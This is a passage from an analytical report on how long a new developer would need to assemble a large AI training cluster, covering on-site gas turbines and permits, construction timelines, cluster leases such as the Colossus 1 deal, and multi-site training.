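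Noble puts average turbine prices at about $3,000 per kilowatt, up from $2,000 six months earlier. The larger target would therefore need $3–5 billion of generating capacity, about a tenth of the cost of the rest of the cluster. Fuel for a steady gigawatt would cost about $350 million a year, with gas at $4 per million British thermal units and fairly inefficient machines. By comparison, leaving $24 billion of computing hardware unused costs its owner $400 million a month if the hardware loses its value over five years. If the chips would otherwise sit unused for a year waiting for a grid connection, the generators pay for themselves.

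An on-site plant still needs a gas pipeline with spare capacity and much of the same scarce equipment as the grid, and lacking either can stop it. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* concludes that going off-grid may avoid connection and permitting delays but does not avoid equipment shortages.

A plant of this size also needs an air permit. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for the affected data centers. Kern reports that the agency returned to normal review on November 16. According to Cleanview, the agency approved about 5 GW of new on-site gas within days, bringing the total for Texas data centers to about 26 GW. Hinojosa has said she has no power to stop data centers that already hold permits, so developers have a strong incentive to get theirs before she takes office.

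### The gas plant for Colossus 2

SpaceXAI put turbines in place before it had an air permit for them. Most of the dispute over this concerns a power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile across the state line from the data center. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality wrote that it understood the turbines to be "mobile" and "temporary", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer. The department did not require a permit for machines that would run for less than a year.

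The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges in an April 2026 lawsuit that the company installed turbines between August 1 and December 18, 2025, and had at least 27, with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, by the following April. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* takes these figures from the court's summary of the complaint. At Colossus 2's efficiency, 495 MW could run roughly 415,000 to 485,000 H100e with every turbine at full power. On these figures, SpaceXAI acquired enough generation for more than four clusters of the smaller size in less than five months.

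The site had 59 turbines by July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, and 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). If the later turbines averaged the same size as the first 27, the plant passed a gigawatt within a year of the first installation. New small turbines take 18 months or more to arrive, so a company can match this pace only by renting existing turbines or taking over someone else's order.

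The permanent plant has moved more slowly. Mississippi issued a permit for 41 turbines on March 10, 2026, seven months after the first temporary ones arrived, and Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026) announced an appeal on April 9. The permanent turbines were then late, and the state let some of the temporary ones run for 17 months instead of 12. That extension would end around January 2027 for the earliest units. In August the company promised to replace its unpermitted turbines with a larger permitted plant, which Tom's Hardware reports could take at least a year. The temporary turbines may therefore have to supply the site for two years, and the company may need another extension.

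The lawsuit could end this sooner. The Justice Department joined the case and asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that the data center mattered to national security, but Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19. On October 30 she also rejected the company's own motion, ruling that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules. She has not decided whether the company broke the law. By the end of October she had also not ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, which could shut down the turbines before trial.

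A shutdown would hurt the company far more than a fine. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*. At one violation a day from August 1, 2025, to the October 30 ruling, the maximum fine would be about $57 million, less than 0.2 percent of the estimated cost of Colossus 2. The court could count more than one violation a day, but the total would probably still be small compared with the value of an extra year of computing.

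These sums exclude the harm to people living nearby. The NAACP estimates that the expanded plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and more than 47 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen, each year.

SpaceXAI had already faced a similar dispute at Colossus 1. It ran as many as 35 turbines that the NAACP said lacked permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Colossus 1 kept the head start the turbines gave it. A rival that copied the method now would take a larger risk because opponents could cite Brown's ruling from the first day. However, the ruling concerns one state's rules and does not bind courts elsewhere.

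### Interruptible supply, batteries and old factories

A grid often has room for a new data center in all but a few hours of the year. A developer that lets the operator cut its supply in those hours can sometimes connect before the utility finishes its upgrades. ERCOT's new framework offers this option to customers that accept cuts when local lines are overloaded. Separately, Senate Bill 6 requires large new customers to accept disconnection in an emergency.

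A training run can tolerate power cuts well, because the operator can save the state of the model and resume later. If the grid cut supply for 1 percent of the year, or 88 hours, a 145-day run would lose about a day and a half, plus the time needed to restart. On $24 billion of hardware written off over five years, the lost use would cost about $48 million a year. Accepting these cuts would probably save the year or two that new lines would take. The developer would still need a study and a substation, so in Texas a newcomer would have to wait for the next group like everyone else. Grid operators may also refuse to say in advance how many hours they will cut, which can worry lenders.

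Batteries can cover short interruptions. A four-hour battery for the larger target would store 4 to 7 gigawatt-hours and cost $1 billion to $1.7 billion at an assumed $250 per kilowatt-hour. It can power a site through an evening peak but not a days-long winter storm, so its main value is making an interruptible connection more reliable. It also smooths sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start and stop together. RAND estimates that disruptions to the supply of key battery components could reduce the effective capacity of on-site systems by about 8 percent by 2030.

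The quickest way to get a grid connection is to buy a site that already has one. A closed aluminum smelter may have had a supply of several hundred megawatts, more than enough for the smaller target, and some cryptocurrency mines have comparable connections. Buying such a site could remove the wait for lines and leave a few months of negotiation and electrical work, though the seller will charge for that advantage. The buyer also has to check that the connection is still live and that the rights to it pass with the land, because a utility may have promised the capacity to someone else or may treat a larger load as a new request. Very few old sites could supply a gigawatt, and an ordinary factory may have far too little even for the smaller target. For example, SpaceXAI put Colossus 1 in a former appliance factory and still needed the turbines.

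### How long a newcomer would wait for power

The ranges below are estimates for a buyer starting in December 2026. Those for on-site gas assume that a regulator lets the plant run.

| Route | Smaller target | Larger target |
|---|---|---|
| Existing industrial connection | 3–12 months | rarely possible |
| On-site gas, rented or already reserved machines | 4–9 months | 12–18 months |
| On-site gas, newly ordered small machines | 2–3 years | 2–4 years |
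| Interruptible grid connection, Texas | 2–3 years | 2–3 years |
| Full grid connection, Texas | 3–4 years | 3–5 years |
| Full grid connection, northern Virginia | up to 7 years | 7 years or more |

The estimate for rented or reserved generators at the larger target depends heavily on one case, Southaven, where the company had unusual resources. A second buyer looking for a gigawatt of small turbines would find fewer left to rent. But OpenAI's engines in Texas suggest that the approach does not depend on one supplier, and a rival could start with whatever generators it found while applying for a grid connection.

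With luck, power for the larger target could arrive in about the same 12 to 20 months as the chips. A company that relied on the grid alone would probably have its chips years before it could switch them on. A government could waive its own permit rules, which would remove the legal risk but wouldn't increase the supply of turbines. China also adds generating capacity much faster than the United States.

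## How long does it take to build and equip the site?

Chips and power that arrived within 20 months would sit unused if the site took longer to build. SpaceXAI filled a disused factory with 100,000 H100s in a little over four months. Projects for Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft that started on empty land took 16 to 33 months to open their first AI buildings.

### From bare ground to a working cluster

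A developer first has to secure land and permits. In the United States these normally include a building permit, water permits and an air permit for the backup diesel generators. Contractors then clear and level the ground, pour foundations, put up a steel frame and enclose it with walls and a roof. Electricians and pipefitters install transformers, switchgear, chillers and coolant pipes. The racks come last, because they need a dry, clean room with power and cooling. Technicians cable them into one network, test each part and run jobs across the whole cluster to find faults that appear only at full scale.

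Crews mostly have to finish a building's shell, then its interior, then install the racks, so these steps set its completion date. Other work can overlap with them. For example, a utility can build the substation while the shell goes up.

A campus of several buildings allows much more overlap between construction and operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes the Texas site in late September 2025, when Building 1 was running and contractors were still finishing Building 2. They had installed some of the chillers at Building 3 and completed the roof of Building 4. The owner could therefore use 127,000 H100-equivalents of computing power about nine months before the campus was due to be finished.

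### How Epoch dates construction

Most of the available dates come from Epoch AI, because few owners publish construction timelines. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch follows sites in free Sentinel-2 satellite images, which show cleared land and new roofs but little detail. It buys sharper images to count cooling units and generators, and checks the results against permits and company statements.

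Epoch AI records three dates for each site: when visible clearing or construction starts, when the site first operates, and when facility power reaches one gigawatt. Satellite images cannot show racks under a roof, so Epoch normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. This allows time for the interior work, the racks and the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch does not count the building as operating until the equipment appears.

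Recent large buildings seem to have needed more than 150 days to go from roof to operation. Building 11 at New Carlisle had its roof by May 10, 2025, and Epoch counts it as operational from December 23, 227 days later. The gap was at least 178 days for Building 16 and at least 239 days for Building 4 at Abilene. The operational dates are estimates, so the comparison is rough, but six to eight months looks like a safer allowance than five.

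A building can also look finished from the outside before it is running. Epoch AI estimated that four buildings at Abilene were running on April 1, 2026. Three weeks later, a post by Oracle, which owns the chips there, implied that only two were. Epoch's *Changelog* records that Epoch then moved its estimated date for the other two to late May and for the last pair from July to November.

Estimates based on cooling equipment can also be wrong. When Epoch mistook the coolers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, its model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling equipment to count, so Epoch relies more on roofs, generators and permits.

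A larger source of confusion is that sources count from different starting points. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction at New Carlisle started in September 2024 and that the first seven buildings were working within seven months. Epoch counts 16 months for the same seven buildings, from the first clearing of the land in February 2024 to operation in June 2025. The longer figure is the better guide for a developer starting with an uncleared field.

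### One year or three and a half?

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives nearly the same range for the time from construction to operation, but a campus may open its first building a year before it reaches a gigawatt.

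No site had reached a gigawatt when Epoch AI published the range, so both ends were forecasts. The short end was SpaceXAI's own 12-month plan for Colossus 2. The long end was probably the 3.6 years that Aigazine's *Elon Musk’s xAI Colossus II Reaches 1 GW in Just One Year* gives for Amazon's campus in Ridgeland, Mississippi. In June 2026, Epoch still expected that campus to have the equivalent of only 630,000 H100s by September 2027.

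Epoch's later records make it possible to check the forecasts. It had expected five sites to pass a gigawatt between January and July 2026, and all five appear to have been late:

- **New Carlisle** passed it by March 23 instead of in January, 25 months after clearing began.
- **Colossus 2** passed it between April 6 and June 15 instead of in February, after 13 to 16 months.
- **Abilene** probably passed it around November 1 instead of in July, after 29 months.
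- **Fairwater Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus** had still not passed it by the end of November. Epoch AI gave them 636 and 676 MW of IT power, or less than 950 MW of facility power even at the higher ratio of 1.4.

The delays for the first three sites were only about two to four months, and Epoch's power estimates also contain errors. But a plan to reach a gigawatt in 12 months has no precedent in this group, since the three sites that reached a gigawatt took between 13 and 29 months.

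### The two Memphis sites

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The site had 25,000 H100e on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2, 131 days after the start. Fortune (2024) reported that Elon Musk, announcing the cluster that weekend, said the whole job took 122 days. The nine-day difference could come from a later starting point.

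xAI started training 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024), though some accounts give 19 days as the time to build the cluster. Training can start on part of a cluster, so technicians may not have installed all 100,000 chips in that time. xAI said it doubled the cluster in another 92 days, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*, but Epoch dates the 200,000th H100e to February 17, 2025, 168 days after the 100,000th. xAI may have counted from the start of work on the expansion.

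BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes SpaceXAI's website as saying the company had been told to expect 24 months. Reusing a 750,000-square-foot factory in Memphis explains much of the time saved. The walls, roof, floor and access roads already existed, and an existing substation supplied part of the early power. SpaceXAI filled the factory with standard liquid-cooled racks, so it did not have to redesign the hall around its chips. At Abilene, by comparison, almost 13 months passed between the first clearing and an image showing Building 1 nearly complete, with its chillers in place.

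The company still had to add cooling, more substations, the racks and a network. In September 2025, workers were replacing the early air-cooled chillers with large cooling towers. Epoch estimates that usable capacity dropped from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e and did not recover until November. Opening a year earlier was probably worth losing a quarter of the cluster for at least seven weeks.

Colossus 2 also began with an existing building. Contractors started clearing land beside it on February 28, 2025. By September 8 they had installed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the first 278,000 H100e were operating on October 19, 233 days after clearing began. The site reached 556,000 by April 6, 2026 and about 1.1 million by June 15, after 472 days. Its gas plant across the state line grew at the same time. The third building is new, and in June its roof was half complete.

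The June figure is less certain than the October one. Epoch based it on the company's stock-market filing, which described a next phase of at least 220,000 more chips, and on signs that the site had enough cooling and power to run them. If technicians installed all of those chips after April 6, they would have had to bring about 44 racks a day into service, compared with seven or eight a day at Abilene's first building. SpaceXAI could have worked on several halls at once or begun installation before April, but some of the chips may also have started running after June 15. The best available estimate for the larger target is therefore 472 days, but it is unconfirmed.

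### Building on empty land

The table gives the time from the first visible work, using Epoch AI's dates. The figures come from Epoch's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* for Fairwater, and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* for Amazon's site.

| Site | Work began | First stage of at least 100,000 H100e | Progress toward 1,000,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (existing building) | April 2024 | 4 months (100,000) | 276,000 after 15 months |
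| Colossus 2 (existing building at first) | February 2025 | 8 months (278,000) | reached after about 16 months |
| Abilene | May 2024 | 16 months (127,000) | reached after about 29 months |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | 16 months (300,000) | 818,000 after 32 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | April 2023 | 30 months (388,000) | 769,000 after 38 months |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | 33 months (446,000) | second building expected after 43 months |

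New Carlisle has been slow to reach a million H100e more because of its chips than because of its construction. In March 2026 it had 910 MW of IT power, enough for about 1.07 million H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency. But Amazon filled it with its own Trainium2 chips, which need more power for the same computation, and got 686,000 H100e. A developer with Blackwell chips could have reached a million H100e there in 25 months.

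Abilene's first two buildings did not have to wait for a substation to be built, an advantage the table doesn't show. The site had had a 200 MW substation since 2022, and the substation's owner expanded it in 2024. Building 1 took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, and Building 2 took almost 19.

The size of the buildings may explain part of Microsoft's longer times. Each building has about 160 MW of IT power at Microsoft's Atlanta site and 369 MW at its Wisconsin site, compared with 57 MW at New Carlisle and 103 MW at Abilene. Small buildings can open one at a time, but a very large one has to be nearly complete before any of it is useful. Microsoft's Fairwater design also pairs the buildings in Atlanta, and Epoch thinks the first was ready before the second. Four sites are too few to prove this explanation, and Microsoft may not have wanted the buildings before it had chips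 for them. Still, a rival in a hurry would do better to use smaller buildings like those at Abilene.

Meta's first five buildings at New Albany, Ohio, took two to three years each, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*. Meta then began putting up five large tents there, which it expected to complete within a year. SynMax, a data company, followed 138 projects from clearing to completion. It found that Meta had built the fastest one, but that Meta's average was slower than the industry's. SynMax concludes that the construction method matters more than the company. It leaves some of Meta's specialized projects out of its typical build times, partly because they carry a higher operating risk.

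### Late, paused and stalled sites

Abilene, a well-funded site, has been modestly delayed. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* gave mid-2026 as the date for the remaining six of its eight buildings. By late July, all six had roofs, but Epoch could not confirm that the last four were operating. Oracle said on September 10 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, and gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimates November 1 for those, which would make them about four months late.

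Construction of the second phase at Fairwater Wisconsin paused in January 2025. A year later the steel frame of Building 2 was going up, and Epoch expects the building to open in February 2027. Microsoft has also replaced the original design for the rest of the campus with a nine-building one. In November 2025 Epoch expected the whole site to be running by September 2027, and it now expects May 2028. But Microsoft opened the first building earlier than planned, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026). The schedule had evidently allowed more than 33 months, so the Wisconsin figure does not show how fast Microsoft could have built.

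A site can also stall almost completely. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that a February 2026 image of the site at Lordstown, Ohio, showed cleared land but no large data-center construction. It gives no completion date. Most of the site is a factory for AI servers, so the data center may not have been the owner's priority.

### What would a first-time builder do worse?

Musk founded xAI, the fastest builder on the list, only nine months before work began on Colossus 1. But xAI had help from NVIDIA that a rival might not get. NVIDIA describes the facility as a joint project of the two companies. Its chief executive credited NVIDIA's infrastructure expertise as well as Musk's team, according to HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It*. Colossus 1 is also famous because it was built so fast, so it is a poor guide to how quickly another new company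 could build.

Experience does not guarantee speed either. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, had the equivalent of 7,800 H100 chips at its site in Denton, Texas, in May 2025. The site took almost nine more months to pass 100,000.

A newcomer's first problem would probably be finding workers. Abilene needed about 3,000 at once, and Epoch tracks 14 other large AI sites in Texas, many of which need the same electricians and pipefitters. The newcomer could hire a developer that already has crews and suppliers. Lancium, which is developing the Abilene campus with Crusoe, told TechRepublic that it could provide about a gigawatt of space a year and hoped to reach a gigawatt a quarter. But the newcomer would have to outbid Lancium's existing customers for that space, much as it would for chips.

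The network is harder to buy as a finished product. Thousands of data flows cross it at once, and when too many take the same path, chips sit idle. NVIDIA claims that its equipment kept data throughput at Colossus 1 at 95 percent, compared with 60 percent for standard Ethernet at that scale. NVIDIA sells the equipment, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. If a poor network cut the efficiency of the smaller target from 40 to 30 percent, the 145-day training run would take 48 days longer.

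Hardware failures are a more persistent problem, and IFP expects that clusters with hundreds of thousands of accelerators will need new ways to handle them. If each chip, together with its share of the cables and power supplies, stops the run once every five years (43,800 hours) on average, the smaller target's cluster of 40,000 Blackwell chips would stop about every 66 minutes, and the larger target's cluster of 400,000 about every 6.6 minutes.

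Each stop also adds the time needed to replace the faulty part, restart, and repeat the work done since the model was last saved. If an experienced team loses 10 minutes per stop, a run on the smaller cluster that needs 145 days of computing takes about 167. If a newcomer's cluster fails twice as often and loses 30 minutes per stop, the run takes about 277 days. On the larger cluster, even the experienced team would lose more time to stops than it spent computing. It would have to cut the loss to about a minute per stop, for example by keeping spare racks running and saving the model much more often.

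These failure rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on the operators. A high initial failure rate would also fall with practice, as technicians replaced weak parts and learned which faults recur. But a rival that copied the Memphis schedule could open its cluster in four months and then lose about four more months to interruptions during its first large run.

Allowing for inexperience, a newcomer would probably need 6 to 10 months from the start of work to bring the smaller target into service in an existing building, or 16 to 24 months on empty land. The larger target would take roughly 18 to 26 months if the builder started with existing buildings or tents, or 28 to 36 months on empty land. Getting land and permits would add to these times, and there is no comparable record of how long that takes. Two to six months seems reasonable for a factory already zoned for industry,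 and six to twelve months for farmland that is not.

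## Can a rival rent or take over a cluster that already exists?

A newcomer that fits out an existing building needs 6 to 10 months to bring the smaller target into service. In May 2026, Anthropic arranged to get nearly three times that capacity within a month by renting all of Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI. Few finished clusters become available, and much of the capacity on offer in late 2026 is at sites that are not ready.

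### The Colossus 1 lease

Anthropic announced the deal on May 6 and said it would get more than 300 MW and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs "within the month", according to its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 276,000 H100e and assumes Anthropic began using it on June 1, 26 days after the announcement. Satellite images cannot confirm that date because they don't show whose software is running. SpaceX, the parent company, charged a reduced fee in May and June while capacity grew, but the fee also covered chips at Colossus 2. One to two months is a fair estimate for the handover. The talks may also have been short, since Musk said he agreed after spending time with Anthropic's leaders the week before, according to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*.

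Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was in a hurry because it had planned for tenfold annual growth and was growing at an eightyfold rate. It wanted the chips mainly for inference (running finished models for users). Inference is easier to start than a large training run because each request needs only a small group of chips, so one slow or broken group hardly affects the others. A tenant that wanted to train would also have to test the whole network and tune its software to it, which could take another month or two.

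### Why the cluster was free

SpaceXAI had moved its training to Colossus 2. It had also struggled to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than 10 miles away, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). An aging network and a mix of chip generations added to the difficulty. When chips train one model together, the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones at every update unless engineers give the slow ones less work.

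Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* goes further, claiming that the mixture made the site unusable for training Grok. That seems too strong. Epoch's breakdown is 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s, so a tenant that left out the B200s would still have 200,000 chips of equal speed, twice the smaller target.

SpaceXAI probably gave up the site because it had a better one and could charge a high rent. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and in its prospectus it described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX expected to sign similar contracts with others.

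Most owners have no such surplus. In November Kress told investors that cloud companies large and small were using all their Nvidia capacity, according to ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*.

### The market for large leases

The shortage of rental capacity began well before November. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that on-demand capacity for every type of GPU was sold out early in the year, and that customers who had capacity would not give it up. By mid-2026 only a few neoclouds still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted up to the full contract value in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *how to price a gpu loan* (2026). A rival with cash therefore has more leverage with a neocloud than with Nvidia. But a neocloud can use the prepayment to fund a new cluster, which the customer then has to wait for.

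The market was at least as tight in the fall. Nebius, a neocloud that had just auctioned some of its capacity, expected to sell all the capacity it would open in 2027, as Ko reports in *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박*.

Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing describes the largest contracts in unusual detail. The table's figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

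| Provider | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | yes, on 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
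| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | into 2033 | only for a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | into 2034 | for a breach or missed deadlines |

Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments whether or not it uses their computing capacity, but it pays only as they deliver it. An amended filing in November raised the minimum for Google to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

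These contracts also show that large customers buy capacity well ahead. Anthropic links its mid-2026 revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier. On that schedule, a newcomer that signed in December 2026 would get its chips between December 2027 and June 2028. Anthropic also buys capacity at shorter notice when demand exceeds its plans, but it usually pays more per unit.

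The SpaceXAI contracts are much more flexible than the others, which can hurt a tenant as well as help it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that under the June terms either side could give 90 days' notice after the first three months. Anthropic could therefore count on only about 180 days of access. A 145-day training run would leave about 35 days to spare, so a tenant that spent two months on preparation would not finish in time. Anthropic has since agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, up from $1.25 billion, and neither side can give notice before January 2027.

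### What would a lease cost?

Published rents vary with the type of contract. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a price of $2.74 an hour per H100, from an index of actual neocloud deals in October, and a median advertised price of $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, 100,000 H100s would cost about $950 million for 145 days, or $2.4 billion for a year.

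Newer chips cost more to rent, even after accounting for their speed. The B200's implied rental price was $9.52 an hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though the price in a contract for thousands of chips could differ. At that rate, a 145-day rental would cost $1.3 billion for the smaller target's 40,000 B200s and about $13 billion for the larger target's 400,000.

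Renting a cluster for a single run would cost much less than building one, which costs $3–5 billion for the smaller target, but few owners will rent for so short a time. Renting 100,000 H100s for three years at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost $7.2 billion, although the rent normally covers electricity and maintenance, which the building cost does not. A rival in a hurry might accept that price and, if its contract allowed, sublet the chips it no longer needed after the first run.

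### Signing for a site that isn't finished

Most of Anthropic's other deals in May were for future capacity. Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, while Google and Broadcom, which helps design Google's TPUs, would start delivering in 2027. $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract even depends on Lambda leasing a building in time. If Lambda fails, Anthropic can withdraw, but it would still lack the cluster.

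A rival that leases a data center before construction starts still has to wait for it to be built. That would take 16 to 24 months for the smaller target and 28 to 36 months for the larger, based on the estimates in the previous section. An experienced landlord might need less time, and Epoch AI finds that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. The landlord may also have a grid connection and a place in Nvidia's queue, which a newcomer would otherwise have to get.

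A building that already has a roof may need only six to eight more months of work. By then the landlord usually has a customer, so a rival could take the space only if that customer withdrew or delayed. A rival might also get capacity at Colossus 2, where Epoch AI expects the third building to open in February 2027 and add about 700,000 H100e, seven times the smaller target. But SpaceXAI may want all of that for itself or its present customers.

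If the owner of a finished cluster is willing, a rival could have the smaller target ready for training two to four months after signing. No finished cluster of the larger size appears to be available. Epoch's early November ranking listed only two single sites with a million H100e, Colossus 2 and Abilene. Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI already share Colossus 2.

### Buying the owner

A rival could try to buy a cluster outright, but owners are reluctant to sell because they earn so much in rent. A buyer would have to pay for that lost income as well as the hardware. SpaceX's June terms covered about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, or roughly $3.25 an hour per H100-equivalent if the chips outside Colossus 1 were Blackwells. At that rate, Colossus 1 brings in nearly $8 billion a year and would repay its estimated $12.9 billion cost in about 20 months, before electricity and staff costs.

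A rival could also buy a whole company. SpaceX acquired the Colossus sites when it absorbed xAI in an all-stock deal, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. Musk ran both companies, so the deal is a poor guide to how quickly an outsider could do the same. Neoclouds may be easier targets. Ko reports that CoreWeave's borrowing costs had jumped by October and that several neoclouds' shares had fallen sharply.

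A rival that buys a neocloud normally takes on its customers' leases, so it collects the rent but can use the chips only when a contract ends or a customer agrees to leave. US merger rules impose a waiting period of at least 30 days on most large deals, and a foreign buyer could face a separate national security review. Six to twelve months seems a reasonable guess for completing the purchase, plus any time left on the leases.

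SpaceXAI is better placed than any buyer because it already owns its clusters and can take back those it rents out. If it gave notice at the first opportunity, Anthropic would lose the chips it rents under one agreement by early April 2027 and those under the other by the end of May. An estimate of SpaceXAI's strength as a rival should therefore include the chips it rents out.

### Can a government order the transfer?

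A government could try to order an owner to hand over its capacity instead of negotiating for it. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed the president to put defense orders ahead of a company's other contracts, though Congress has to renew the law periodically. There appears to be no public case of a government using such powers to move a frontier training cluster from one developer to another.

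The physical handover could be as quick as at Colossus 1 if the staff cooperated. The existing users would need time to save their work, and the new user would have to load its software and data. The whole process could plausibly take one to three months for either target. Lawsuits could make it longer, and the displaced companies would probably demand compensation.

Only a government with a large enough cluster within its reach can take one over. Both sites with a million H100e in Epoch's ranking are in the United States. Another country could seize smaller clusters on its territory, including foreign-owned ones, but it might then lose access to replacement chips and technical support.

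### Can several small clusters do one run?

A rival that cannot find 100,000 H100e in one place might look for five clusters of 8,000 Blackwell chips each. To train one model on all of them, it would usually put a full copy of the model at each site and train each copy on different data. At each update, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and average them, so the copies stay identical.

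The amount of data the sites must exchange depends on the size of the model. If a model has a trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and each takes two bytes, one set of changes is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Suppose two sites share the 145-day run, which consists of 500,000 updates with 25 seconds of computing each. A link of one terabit per second would need 16 seconds for each exchange. If the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take 238 days. A link ten times as fast would cut that to about 154 days, and sending some of the data during the computation would shorten it further.

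The sites can also exchange changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site makes hundreds of updates on its own before the sites combine their copies of the model. With one exchange per 100 updates, even the slower link would add less than a day to the run. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more computing to reach the same quality.

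Experience with these methods at frontier scale is limited. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 across several data centers, but did not say how far apart they were or how many chips it used in total. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained its INTELLECT-1 model on three continents in late 2024 and kept its chips computing 83 to 96 percent of the time. That model had 10 billion parameters, and training it took roughly 1/8,000 of the computation that Epoch estimates for Grok 4.

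A rival could have the same trouble SpaceXAI had in Memphis, even with experienced engineers and sites that are close together. Distance alone is unlikely to explain that trouble. Light takes less than a tenth of a millisecond to cover 10 miles of fiber. That delay hardly matters if the sites communicate once per update, but it matters much more if they split a single copy of the model, because they then have to exchange results many times within each update.

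Pooling two nearby clusters over fast private fiber might slow a rival's computing by 5 to 10 percent. Using five clusters rented from different owners would probably slow it more, since the slowest site, or a failure at any site, could hold up the rest. The rival would also need months to arrange the links and get the software working.

### Who is shut out?

Cluster owners can refuse a customer for many reasons. Musk offered to lease to other AI companies, but only those whose efforts he considers good for humanity. Google, Amazon and Microsoft compete with many of the developers they supply, and Anthropic warns in its filing that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Chip suppliers and governments can also restrict whom an owner serves. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to keep at least 51 percent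 of their services for non-Chinese firms (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*).

Renting is also a poor option for a company that needs secrecy. The landlord controls the building and can measure how much power the tenant uses and for how long. Encryption may protect the model and its training data, but it cannot hide that a cluster has run at full load for five months. The terms of a large lease can become public too, as the Colossus price did two weeks after the announcement, when SpaceX filed to sell its shares. A company using a stolen training method would have to trust its landlord not to ask questions, and the landlord could switch off the machines at any time.

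## How long does the whole take for a buyer free of export controls?

A well-funded newcomer that converts existing buildings and generates its own power would need about a year to open a cluster of 100,000 H100e, and a little over two years for one of a million. With luck, it could lease a facility and open the smaller cluster in three months. If it waited for a full grid connection in Texas, either cluster would take at least three years.

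### Adding up the steps

A buyer can pursue chips, power and a building at the same time, so the opening date depends on the critical path, here the longest of three chains:

- chips, then installation;
- power, then installation;
- site search and permits, then construction (which here includes installation).

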